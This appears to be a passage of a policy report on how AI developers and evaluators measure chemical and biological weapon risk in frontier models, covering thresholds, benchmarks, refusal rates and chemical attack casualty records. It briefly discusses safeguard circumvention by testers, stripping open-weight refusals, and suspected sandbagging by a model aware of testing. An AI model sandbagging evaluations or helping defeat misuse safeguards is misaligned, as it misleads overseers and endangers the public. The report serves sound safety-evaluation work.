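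Evaluators could publish the lowest category score next to the average, but with many small categories, the lowest score will be low partly by chance. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* proposes using only the scores relevant to a particular scenario. Applied to misuse, this would also help with capability averages, which can make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that is excellent at planning but useless at the technical step where attackers usually fail may have a high average and still add very little to their chances of success.

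Safety scores are weakest as evidence for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing or run it without the developer's filters. If A in the example had open weights and an attacker removed its safeguards completely, its safety score would fall from 90 to 0 and its index would rise from 8 to 80. It would become the most risky of the three models instead of the least, with no change in capability. Concordia AI found in 2025 that open-weight and closed models generally had similar capability and safety scores, although open-weight models scored notably lower in biology. Models with the same safety score may still not be equally protected, because the developer of a closed model can repair a safeguard after release. The Commons committee proposes "stronger safeguards for irreversible release", which for an open-weight model have to be in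 place before release.

A high safety score still has some value for an open model, because many people will use the model through somebody else's website with its refusals intact, and removing the refusals takes some skill. An evaluator could report one index for ordinary use and another that assumes no safeguards. For a closed model, the second index would show how much of its safety depends on keeping the weights secure.

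The scores also have no fixed relation to a capability threshold. A 38% rise in a biological index doesn't show whether a model can now help a novice make a weapon, because the index doesn't specify an attacker, a baseline or an amount of harm. Comparisons with human experts are more informative, but they still measure test performance rather than uplift. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, access to mid-2025 language models did not clearly increase how many novices completed the laboratory work. The International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts, warns that "benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk" (quoted in Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*, 2026).

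*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, and an index that mixes capability with safety can't serve directly as either. The index falls when safeguards improve, so it can't show whether a model has reached a capability threshold. It also doesn't estimate how many people will attempt attacks or how much damage they will do, so it doesn't measure risk in the strict sense. Concordia AI's August headline mentions a "key threshold", so version 2.0 may have linked its scores to a fixed level. Unless that level comes from a threat scenario, the platform is still better suited to comparing models than to deciding whether one needs stronger safeguards.

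### Zones with a response attached

Shanghai AI Lab's report of July 2025 starts from the decision and works back to the tests. It applies the framework that the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI, which analyses a threat by its deployment environment, its source and the capability that makes it possible. From this analysis the laboratory derives two boundaries. A red line marks an outcome that it considers unacceptable, and a yellow line marks a threat scenario that could lead there and so gives early warning. The boundaries separate three zones:

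- green, where the developer can deploy the model routinely and keep monitoring it;
- yellow, where the developer has to strengthen its mitigations and control deployment;
- red, where the developer has to suspend development, deployment or both until it has adequately reduced the risk.

The laboratory tested 18 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. For self-replication and for deception and scheming, most models were green and some reasoning models were yellow. Most models were yellow for persuasion because they changed opinions effectively. How well a model persuades is separate from how often it tries to manipulate. All of these models are more than a year old, so their ratings do not describe current models.

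For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory did not place most models firmly in either zone. It reported that it could not rule out the yellow zone and needed more detailed threat modelling before it could claim more. OpenAI used the same standard of evidence in its first announcement about Astra. A numerical index would have made this uncertainty harder to show, because it gives a model a value even when nobody knows what the value implies.

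Unlike a Risk Index, a zone specifies what a developer should do next, but it can also mix capability and safety. In the laboratory's tests of hazardous biological and chemical knowledge, each task measures both a model's knowledge and how readily it refuses, but the summary table gives each task only one zone. A knowledgeable model that usually refuses and a less knowledgeable one that never does could both be rated yellow. They would need different responses, because the first depends on safeguards that someone might defeat, while the second may become dangerous only when a later version has more knowledge.

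The laboratory could fix this by printing the knowledge score and the refusal rate next to each zone. Both matter for the decision because a developer whose model is in the red zone must reduce the risk, but not necessarily the capability. A newer edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026), also sets out practical ways to mitigate the risks.

### What a test report should disclose

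STREAM addresses the more basic problem that readers often can't tell what a published score measures. McCaslin and colleagues developed the standard with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capability and comes with a three-page template for developers. It lists what a developer should report about each test, and outsiders can use the same list to grade the report. STREAM does not score models or assign them to zones.

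Several items on the list would let readers tell inability from refusal. The developer should state the exact version it tested, which safeguards were active and how testers drew out the model's abilities. To make clear what the result means, it should also report which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, how many times it ran the test, how uncertain the result is and how well people do on the same questions. If it has no human comparison, it should explain why and offer a different comparison.

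An entry that followed these rules might report the following invented results. Testers ran a variant without refusal training, with all filters off, ten times on 120 troubleshooting questions. It averaged 62%, with a best run of 68%, while specialists averaged 55%. The developer had decided before the test that a score below 45% would rule out the capability, so this result does not rule it out. If the report gave only "62% on laboratory troubleshooting", readers could not tell whether the released model had refused some questions, whether 62% was a good score, or what it meant for the threshold.

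McCaslin and colleagues found that model reports often leave out details of this kind. Some developers also change public benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, turned the multiple-choice questions of ProtocolQA, a laboratory benchmark, into open-ended ones for its o3 model. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such a change can improve a test, but readers can't compare the new result with older ones unless the developer documents the change.

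Under the standard, developers should also report how they reached their conclusion, including how long staff had to interpret the results before release, any notable disagreements among them, and what evidence would have shown the conclusion to be wrong. This information is hard for a company to publish, and it matters most when a launch date is close. If staff had two days to read the results and half of them thought the model had crossed the threshold, an outsider would have good reason to put less trust in the company's conclusion that it had not.

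When some details of a chemical or biological test could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Readers then have to trust that body's judgment, but they no longer have to rely on the developer alone.

STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a developer can get full marks for honestly describing a poor benchmark. It also covers capability, not safeguards, so a report could satisfy every item on the list without including any results from attacks on the released model. A matching list for safeguards would need other items, such as how many people attacked the model, how long they had, how many attempts they made, whether they knew which protections were in place, and whether the developer changed those protections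 after the test.

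## Why chemical thresholds are usually joined to biological ones

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all judge chemical weapons under the same thresholds as biological ones, and a model can reach these through its abilities in biology alone. Safeguards then cover its chemical abilities too, even though nobody has established how capable it is in chemistry. This may be a reasonable way to save effort, because the two hazards have a lot in common. But they differ in how many people an attack can kill, and probably in what limits attackers.

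### What each level requires of a chemical attack

The table compares the wording of OpenAI (April 2025), Anthropic (July 2026) and Google (April 2026). OpenAI's Critical level has two rows because a model can reach it in either of two ways. CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's short names for its thresholds on known and new weapons.

| Level | Who uses the model | What the model must make possible | Wording tied to biology |
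| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI High | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Help that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats" | None |
| OpenAI Critical, through expert help | An expert | "a highly dangerous novel threat vector" | The example is a new agent as dangerous as those in the top US biological category |
| OpenAI Critical, through automation | Nobody, since the model works alone with tools | The full engineering or synthesis cycle of "a regulated or novel biological threat" | Covers biological threats only |
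| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Significant help to "create/obtain and deploy chemical and/or biological weapons" | None |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Design and deployment of a new agent without one of the few world-leading specialists | Harm on the scale of COVID-19 |
| Google CBRN uplift level 1 | Low to medium resourced actors | Uplift "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale" | None |
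| Google CBRN Tracked Capability Level | Low to medium resourced actors | "material risk of CBRN attacks that could result in significant but not severe harm" | None |

Suppose four science graduates want to release a known nerve agent in a crowded place. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives them meaningful help in making the agent, whereas the wording of Anthropic's CB-1 extends to deployment. A model that could help the graduates make the agent but not release it might therefore reach High but not CB-1. This difference matters in chemistry because a group can succeed in making an agent and still do badly at releasing it.

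CB-1 also requires weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, which few chemical attacks could approach. On a strict reading, the case of the four graduates might therefore never be enough to put a model at CB-1. Anthropic evidently reads the wording more loosely, because it names chemical weapons in the threshold and blocks some requests about them.

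The higher levels cover chemistry less fully. If a model connected to laboratory equipment could make a banned nerve agent from start to finish without human help, it would presumably be High, since a novice could use it, and OpenAI would need strong safeguards before releasing it. But it would not be Critical through automation, because OpenAI limits that route to biological threats, or through expert help, because the agent isn't new. OpenAI would therefore have no duty under this category to halt development, though it would if the model could make a regulated virus in the same way.

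Anthropic's CB-2 names chemical weapons, but a footnote specifies weapons that could cause events with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. No chemical attack has killed anywhere near that many people, and it is hard to see how one could.

CB-2 also rests on Anthropic's assumption that "scarce human expertise" is the main barrier to developing new weapons. A model reaches the threshold by replacing that expertise. The team in the scenario has millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes, and lacks only a specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world. If the main barrier in chemistry is something else, such as production, a model could replace the specialist and the team would still fail. Anthropic revised this threshold in May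 2026 to fit its threat model better, but the current version makes the same assumption about both chemical and biological weapons.

Google's wording applies equally to chemical and biological hazards, and a chemical scenario counts if the harm is large enough. But Google hasn't published its reference scenarios, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them is chemical.

### The case for a joint threshold

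OpenAI explains why it tests biology first, but none of the three companies argues at length in its framework for combining chemical and biological hazards. The case for combining them is fairly easy to make.

The same people may want both kinds of weapon. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons, under the same leaders and with the same money. Each framework also describes one type of attacker for both kinds of weapon. The novice in OpenAI's framework and the science graduate in Anthropic's could turn to either, and a group that failed at one might try the other.

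Many of the useful skills also overlap. In both fields, a beginner has to find the right literature, adapt a procedure to poor equipment and work out why an experiment failed. Toxins, which are poisons that living things produce, belong to both fields in law. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists two, ricin and saxitoxin, among its most tightly controlled substances, and the Biological Weapons Convention also bans toxins as weapons. A developer with separate thresholds would need a rule for which one covered ricin.

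The best practical reason to join the two thresholds may be that they share safeguards. For models that it treats as having CB-1 capabilities, Anthropic uses real-time classifiers on conversations, controls on who is exempt from them, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, rapid responses to new jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model's weights. Engineers have to adapt the classifiers to each subject, but security against theft helps prevent both chemical and biological misuse. A developer that has built these safeguards for biology already has most of what a separate chemical threshold would require.

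A joint threshold also saves testing time. Few experts can judge whether a model's advice would help a weapon-maker, and OpenAI uses their time first on the hazard it considers more severe. Joining the two hazards requires only that they call for roughly the same response at roughly the same time, even if one is more dangerous than the other.

### How many people chemical attacks have killed

Chemical agents do not spread from person to person as infections do. Residue on victims can harm rescuers, and some hospital staff fell ill after the Tokyo attack, but the harm does not keep spreading from there. The number of casualties depends on how much agent the attacker makes and how well it reaches people, whereas a contagious disease can kill far more people than the attacker exposed.

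The following attacks are among the best documented. The death tolls for Halabja and Ghouta are disputed.

| Attack | Attacker | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halabja, Iraq, 1988 | Iraqi military | About 3,200 to 5,000 |
| Matsumoto, Japan, 1994 | Aum Shinrikyo | 8 |
| Tokyo subway, 1995 | Aum Shinrikyo | 13, or 14 with a victim who died in 2020 |
| Ghouta, Syria, 2013 | Syrian government forces, according to the United States and its allies | Estimates from 281 to more than 1,400 |
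| Khan Shaykhun, Syria, 2017 | Syrian government, according to a joint investigation by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Roughly 90 to 100 |

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Only Halabja clearly meets that definition, although Ghouta might if the injured are counted. In both places the attackers appear to have had military weapons and delivery systems. OpenAI's High level concerns non-state groups, and the two attacks by such a group killed 8 people in one case and 13 or 14 in the other. After the Tokyo attack more than 5,000 people sought medical care, but most had mild symptoms or none. That attack would not meet OpenAI's definition, though it might narrowly have met California's legal test of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

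These figures support the view that chemical attacks are less severe, but they don't show that chemical weapons should come second in testing, because non-state groups have killed even fewer people with biological weapons. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and Aum's biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. A developer that set priorities by the record of terrorist attacks alone would therefore test chemistry first. OpenAI ranks biology first, citing its "higher potential severity", which is a claim about what an attack could do.

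The few recorded attacks are a poor guide to the worst case, and none was by a group with a capable AI model. But they suggest that likelihood and severity contribute differently to the expected harm from each hazard. A chemical attack may be more likely to succeed and kill dozens, while a biological one may be much less likely to succeed but could kill millions, so a threshold set at one level of harm will fit one of them badly.

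### Whether knowledge is what attackers lack

A model supplies knowledge, so the uplift it gives an attacker depends on how much a lack of knowledge limits that attacker. The argument for separate thresholds is that chemical attackers often run into other limits first, especially materials and production.

The inspection system of the OPCW, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, is consistent with this view. Member states declare certain chemicals and the plants that make or use them, and OPCW inspectors check the declarations. This system makes sense if controlling materials and facilities can stop a weapons programme. In July 2023 the OPCW announced that it had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, so anyone who wants a chemical weapon has fewer places to steal one and is more likely to have to make it.

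Two invented attackers show what follows for a threshold. Each has two obstacles, and each starts with a 6% chance of success.

| | Knows enough | Obtains materials and produces the agent | Succeeds | Succeeds with perfect advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical attacker | 60% | 10% | 6% | 10% |
| Biological attacker | 10% | 60% | 6% | 60% |

Perfect advice adds 4 percentage points for the chemical attacker and 54 for the biological one. If the real obstacles differed even half as much, we could infer very little about how much a model helps with chemistry from evidence that it helps with biology.

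Aum's history gives this argument some support. The cult had money, trained chemists and a plant meant to make sarin by the tonne, but it never got production working at that scale. In Tokyo it released an impure agent by a crude method. Its chemists already had much of the textbook knowledge a model could have given them.

The same history also shows a weakness in the argument, because production depends partly on knowledge. A group that has the equipment but can't get a process to work reliably lacks practical skill, and a model that is good at troubleshooting might supply some of it. The two columns in the table would then not be independent, and the chemical attacker could gain more than 4 points. A model might also help someone plan how to obtain materials, which is presumably why Anthropic's CB-1 includes the wording "create/obtain". The physical limit would remain, and the police and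 suppliers would have more chances to notice an attack that needs large amounts of controlled chemicals.

For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig and his colleagues interviewed former members of the cult about how it developed its weapons. They judged its biological programme a failure and its chemical programme more capable than the Tokyo attack suggested, and concluded that chemical weapons seem more accessible than biological ones to terrorists who want to kill many people. If that is right, a chemical attacker needs less help, so a weaker model might provide enough of it, or even a strong model might add little. Models would have to be tested on chemistry to find out which is true.

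### Safeguards without a chemical finding

In a footnote to its 2025 framework, OpenAI writes that it will build safeguards against both biological and chemical hazards but use biological tests as the indicators for the High and Critical thresholds across the whole category. It therefore doesn't need a chemical result to apply either threshold.

OpenAI first put this into practice on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. As a precaution, the company treated it as High in the biological and chemical category. In the system card, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, the threshold it gave for High. The written threshold also covers chemical threats, which OpenAI's explanation did not mention, so the company's doubt about biology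 led it to take a precaution on chemistry as well.

Anthropic had made a similar decision two months earlier, when its thresholds still covered all four CBRN hazards. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, its threat models focused on biological risks, and its tests included trials on acquiring biological weapons and questions about virology. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it applied the stronger safeguards.

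Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, lists five automated tests, three relevant to CB-1 and two to CB-2, all of them biological. Anthropic states that it "did not conduct dedicated chemical weapons red-teaming", meaning that no experts tried to get help with such weapons from the model. It still monitored for chemical risks and blocked "high-priority non-dual-use chemical weapons content". This probably leaves most chemistry with ordinary industrial uses unblocked. Chemistry therefore has its own safeguards within the joint category, but they are apparently narrow.

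The same document includes an organic chemistry benchmark in a separate section on the model's usefulness in the life sciences. Anthropic does not use the benchmark as evidence about weapons.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, continues this approach. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. In the July document, Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, so it treats models as having passed it to be cautious. The summary for Opus 5.5 gives a joint conclusion for chemical and biological risks, with no separate result for chemistry, and describes the safeguards as "expanded biological safeguards". Anthropic also treats a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as having CB-1 capabilities and gives it the same protections as Opus 5.

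Anthropic has a reasonable defence for doing little to settle the CB-1 question. It argues that whether a model has really crossed a threshold matters less if the model already has the safeguards that threshold requires. A careful chemical study of Opus 5.5 might have taken months of experts' time without changing the release. The safeguards are also useful whether or not the model is dangerous in chemistry, provided they don't block too much legitimate work.

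That defence does not cover CB-2, where Anthropic's conclusion was negative. A negative finding means the model doesn't need the higher level's protections, so a gap in the evidence could leave it with too few. Anthropic writes that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and kept several weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for that model. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the Mythos 5.1 decision, found that it rested mostly on sessions in which experts and non-experts tried to get help from the model. Mythos 5.1 failed to show strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. Such weaknesses could also limit a model's help with chemistry, but this is an inference from its general ability.

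The public evidence about CB-2 for Opus 5 came from biology. In one experiment, Anthropic asked models to plan a protein-design project with a budget of 24 hours and $10,000, and to deliver 30 proteins that would attach to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5, an earlier version of Mythos 5.1, delivered all 30. In two attempts, Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs and then nothing in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. The same problem would probably hurt a long chemistry project, but the experiment doesn't show how good the model's chemical ideas would be. That missing evidence may matter little, because very few chemical weapons could do harm on the scale that CB-2 specifies.

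A joint threshold can also miss a dangerous chemical capability. Biological tests are a cautious substitute for chemical ones only if models become dangerous in biology first. If a model could help a novice make a chemical weapon but was weak in biology, OpenAI's indicators would stay below the threshold and the tests would not prompt the company to add safeguards, although its Safety Advisory Group could still act on other evidence. This is unlikely to affect the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic now, because both companies already treat them as over the lower threshold. It could affect a small model trained mainly on chemistry, or one whose developer had removed hazardous biology from the training data but left the chemistry in.

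A developer could fix both problems with less work than a second set of safeguards would take. It could keep the joint threshold, so that evidence from either field triggers protection, and publish a separate finding for each field. The chemical finding could be as short as "not tested" or "cannot rule out". Concordia AI already scores models separately on chemical and biological risks, so separate scoring is practical even for an outside organisation with much less access to the models than the developer has.

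### Whether Google's lower level fits chemistry better

Google's Tracked Capability Level is the only threshold in the table for harm that is "significant but not severe". That description seems to fit what a small group could do with a chemical weapon, judging by the casualty figures. Aum's attacks killed and injured enough people to count as significant harm, but far fewer than the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

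Google says only that the new levels are meant to capture significant risks that may appear at a lower threshold than its Critical Capability Levels, and it applies this one to CBRN threats in general. The connection with chemistry is an inference. Other hazards might also cause significant harm without reaching the severe level, such as a radiological device that contaminated a city centre or a biological attack with an agent that doesn't spread between people.

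*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the lower level because it brings in risk management before harm could become severe. But it objects that only the words "significant" and "severe" separate this level from the critical one, and that Google doesn't explain how they differ in practice. This matters for chemistry because a plausible chemical attack could fall on either side of the line. The attack on Khan Shaykhun, for example, would count as severe if the threshold were 50 deaths, but not if it were 1,000.

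The two definitions also differ in that only the critical level refers to expected harm, so a series of small chemical attacks might together count towards it even if each one fitted the lower level.

Chemistry would receive more protection at the critical level than at the lower one. At both levels, Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing a model outside the company. Only the critical level adds an alert threshold, a safety case and a recommended level of security for the model's weights. Less protection may be proportionate for an attack that kills a dozen people, but stolen weights can't be recovered, and a thief could use them for larger attacks too. The lower level also covers all four CBRN hazards together, so Google could decide that a model had reached it on biological evidence alone, as OpenAI and Anthropic can with their joint thresholds.

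## What chemical capability tests show and miss

A developer that wanted to publish a separate chemical finding could use tests that researchers have already written. Most of the several available tests measure what a model knows or whether it refuses. Few come close to testing whether it could help solve the practical problems that kept Aum Shinrikyo from making sarin on the scale it had planned.

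### What each kind of test measures

| Kind of test | What the model has to do | How evaluators score it | Part of a threat model it represents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazardous knowledge (WMDP-Chem) | Choose one of four answers to questions on facts close to weapons work | Share correct, with 25% expected from guessing | Background knowledge an attacker would otherwise look up |
| Refusal (SOSBench-Chem) | Respond to openly harmful requests based on regulations | Share refused | The safeguards in the attacker's way, not a step in the attack |
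| General chemistry (ChemBench) | Answer questions from across ordinary chemistry | Share correct, compared with chemists | General skill that many steps draw on |
| Expert red-teaming | Help a specialist who plays the attacker in a long conversation | The specialist's judgment, often guided by a scoring sheet | Planning or troubleshooting, depending on the scenario |

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Shanghai AI Lab used its chemistry questions to set a warning line in 2025. According to osint4cbrne, in *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a blog post about AI and chemical weapons, the line was 43.3%, the score of human experts. That is a low bar once guessing is taken into account. If experts knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest, then:

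k + 0.25 × (1 − k) = 0.433, so k ≈ 0.24

By this estimate, the experts knew roughly a quarter of the answers. A model above the line can recall more of these facts than the experts could, but it may still be unable to guide anyone through making a weapon.

The paper introducing *SciHazard* (2026), a newer benchmark covering 12 disciplines, criticizes WMDP, SOSBench and similar tests for measuring factual recall instead of realistic misuse. It also criticizes the automated judges that score many written answers. These judges often lack subject expertise and score answers by how they sound, so they might rate a fluent answer as dangerous even when its chemistry is useless.

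A large number of questions doesn't solve this problem. ChemSafetyBench has over 30,000 prompts on the properties of chemicals, the legality of their uses and methods of making them. But Heidenreich's *A Safety Benchmark for Chemistry LLMs* explains that these come from about 1,700 controlled substances. That is roughly 18 prompts per substance, and some differ only in the jailbreak added to the request.

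ChemBench has a better human comparison, but its questions are less related to weapons. It tests language models on more than 2,700 questions and compares their scores with those of surveyed chemists. In 2024, Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions* reported that models outscored the chemists in every topic area. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reported that models still outscored chemists on average in Stanford's 2026 index. But the 2024 study also found that models could not reliably apply chemical reasoning or judge how well they had done. A chemist may notice when a model is confidently wrong, but a novice probably won't, so a model with a given score can help novices less than chemists, and most thresholds are about novices.

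### Why WMDP-Chem scores stayed flat

Concordia AI reported in 2025 that WMDP-Chem scores had risen only slightly over the previous year and varied little between models. Models may have made little progress in hazardous chemistry, or most may already have known nearly everything the test could measure. TakeOverBench's *Chemical weapons development*, a page on a benchmark-tracking website, favours the second explanation and says the test shows signs of saturation, but the only reason it gives is the test's age.

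Researchers have studied the same problem in biology. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each test-taker. In a common version:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a = 1 and a model improves from θ = 4 to θ = 5, its chance of answering an easy question (b = 0) correctly rises from 98% to 99%, while its chance on a hard question (b = 5) rises from 27% to 50%. On a test with 90 of these easy questions and 10 of the hard ones, the average score rises only from 91% to 94%, although the model has become much better at the hard questions.

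Ellison and colleagues found that many biology tasks no longer gave useful information about new models. Recent gains came mostly from difficult tasks, which researchers believe are more relevant to real-world risk. The study's data can't show whether chemistry follows the same pattern, but anyone with question-by-question results for WMDP-Chem could run the same analysis.

Even without that analysis, the level of the score helps in interpreting a small rise. A small rise from 55% suggests slow progress, while one from 90% suggests a test near its ceiling, especially if some of the official answers are wrong and nobody could score 100%. If a small, old model does almost as well as the newest one, the test no longer distinguishes between them. When every model misses the same questions, chemists can check whether those questions are hard, badly written or about facts that rarely appear in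 public text.

The most direct evidence would come from giving the same models a harder chemistry test. OpenAI has done something close to this with harmless chemistry. In November 2026 it introduced MedChemBench, which has 99 problems from published drug research. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* gives these scores:

| Model | Share of available credit |
| --- | --- |
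| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 82.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 84.5% |

Models clearly improved at this kind of chemistry during 2026. The three newest score so closely that, with only 99 problems, the differences could easily be chance. Their similar scores therefore raise the same question as WMDP-Chem. One clue is OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra did worse at choosing compounds and predicting their numerical properties than at reconstructing molecules and explaining evidence. Laboratory measurements vary, so even an excellent chemist might not get full credit for predicting them.

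These models are newer than the ones in Concordia AI's 2025 report, so their scores can't establish what happened that year. The UK government's test results are better evidence because they cover the same period.

A score can also stay flat because a model deliberately underperforms, which is called sandbagging. Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2's results on the biological tests for OpenAI's High level fell slightly. He worries about sandbagging, partly because OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could tell when it was being tested, but he has no direct evidence of it on those tests. Testers could look for sandbagging in chemistry by briefly training a copy of the model on similar questions. If the copy's score jumped after very little training, the model probably already had the knowledge.

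### Refusals in chemistry

Concordia AI found in 2025 that 30% of models refused more than 80% of harmful requests on SOSBench-Chem, while 25% refused fewer than 40%. Refusal rates had barely improved over the year. These figures may be out of date, since Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving in general.

Models did somewhat better in chemistry than on the matching biology test, where only 15% of models refused more than 80% of requests. This is surprising because the leading companies have put more work into biology safeguards. One possible reason is that a request naming a banned chemical is easy to recognize. Another is that Concordia AI's sample included many developers without strong safeguards in either field.

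A model that refuses a blunt request may still give in to a determined attacker. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says its testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, and that this was often much easier outside biology. For biological requests, the time experts needed to get around the safeguards rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. The institute, a government body that has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems, gives no such figure for chemistry.

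An attacker may not need to make a harmful-sounding request. In autumn 2026, the data and testing company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 realistic chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. It developed the test with the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, models usually answered even when they recognized that a question was dual-use. Scale had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

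That result is worrying, but a model that refused every dual-use question would be useless to much of the chemical industry. The problem is that the models didn't distinguish between the cases. A developer could use DualChem to check whether a new safeguard makes a model refuse riskier requests more often, which a test containing only openly harmful requests can't show.

DualChem also measures accuracy, which was typically 50% across about 30 models and about 67% for the best one, so models still have plenty of room to improve on this test. If a project depended on five independent answers, a model with 67% accuracy would get all five right in about 13% of attempts, and one with 50% accuracy would do so in about 3%. Real users would probably do better because they can check answers and ask again. FedScoop mentions no human score on the same questions, so it is hard to say whether 67% is impressive.

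### The UK institute's results

The AI Security Institute wrote a chemistry test of more than 280 open-ended questions on designing experiments, laboratory techniques, the output of computer tools and general knowledge. People with relevant doctorates or equivalent experience scored 48%. A model first outscored them in the third quarter of 2024, about half a year after models outscored the experts in biology.

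By late 2025 the best models scored 60% above the experts in biology, and the institute described chemistry as "quickly catching up". Concordia AI found little movement on WMDP-Chem over roughly the same period. The institute's test is harder to pass by guessing and leaves more room for top scores to rise, so the contrast suggests that WMDP-Chem had stopped measuring much of the models' progress. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the institute tracked the best model so far while Concordia AI looked at a wide range of models.

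The institute's way of reporting scores also makes chemistry look further behind than it may be. It divides each model's score by the experts' score, and the experts did worse in biology, at 38%. A model that scored 65% on both tests would be 71% above the biology experts but only 35% above the chemistry experts.

Two of the institute's other tests are closer to an attacker's work. One is a set of questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Experts scored 38% on the chemistry questions, and by December 2025 every leading model the institute tested could outperform human experts at troubleshooting. The largest lead the report gives for this skill, almost 90% above the experts, is in biology.

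The other is a long task in which a model writes a complete laboratory protocol. Automated graders score it out of 10, and a score below 5 means the protocol lacks something essential. One of the three tasks in the published results is a chemistry protocol. Models began to produce workable protocols in late 2024. The institute tried some of them in a real laboratory to check the scoring, but it doesn't say whether the chemistry protocol was among them. Its tests of advice based on photographs include two tasks in bacteriology, one in virology and none in chemistry.

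### How much less chemistry is tested

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared their published tests in 2025. Some of its findings on chemical and biological testing were:

| Model | Tests for biology | Tests for chemistry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Virology tasks, evasion of DNA-order screening, laboratory skills, advanced research | None, inside or outside the company |
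| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Six kinds, including an outside assessment | None listed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Three sets of multiple-choice questions and open-ended questions from experts | WMDP-Chem |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Three benchmarks | WMDP-Chem |

Both companies that reported a chemistry test relied on WMDP-Chem, the benchmark on which Concordia AI found little difference between models. Google DeepMind also had specialists question Gemini on biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, but the review doesn't mention chemical ones.

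Similarly, Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 report covered biological and chemical risks, but the abstract of the February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* lists five risk areas that include neither.

Newer documents from the leading companies also concentrate on biology, as Anthropic's did for Claude Opus 5. In November 2026, OpenAI found that both of its GPT-6.2 models met its High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. The section of the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on these capabilities has "Biological and Chemical" in its title, but its subheadings refer to tests for High and Critical *biological* capabilities.

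OpenAI is still adding biology tests. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes one in which the model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics. In another, the model develops new methods for computational biology, including some for predicting the properties of molecules, a task close to chemistry. An outside company also tested how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out alone.

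The companies measure skill in chemistry, but mostly to show that their models are useful. MedChemBench appeared in the same month as the GPT-6.2 card, and OpenAI presents it as a step towards better medicines. A developer could cite such results in its safety report with little extra work. The results would mainly be relevant to thresholds about experts designing new chemical agents, because choosing a promising compound is a different skill from producing a known one with poor equipment.

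CAISSI's work may narrow the gap. A Scale executive told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry when the company asked where to begin. The osint4cbrne post argues that the work would still leave out whether a model can help analysts *detect* a weapons programme from customs records, satellite images and similar sources. That ability matters for defence, but measuring it wouldn't help a developer decide whether a model had crossed a threshold for helping attackers.

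The same post suggests that the OPCW acknowledged the testing gap in a March 2026 report on AI. This claim is uncertain because the post supports it with commentary from November 2025, before the report came out.

### From good answers to successful people

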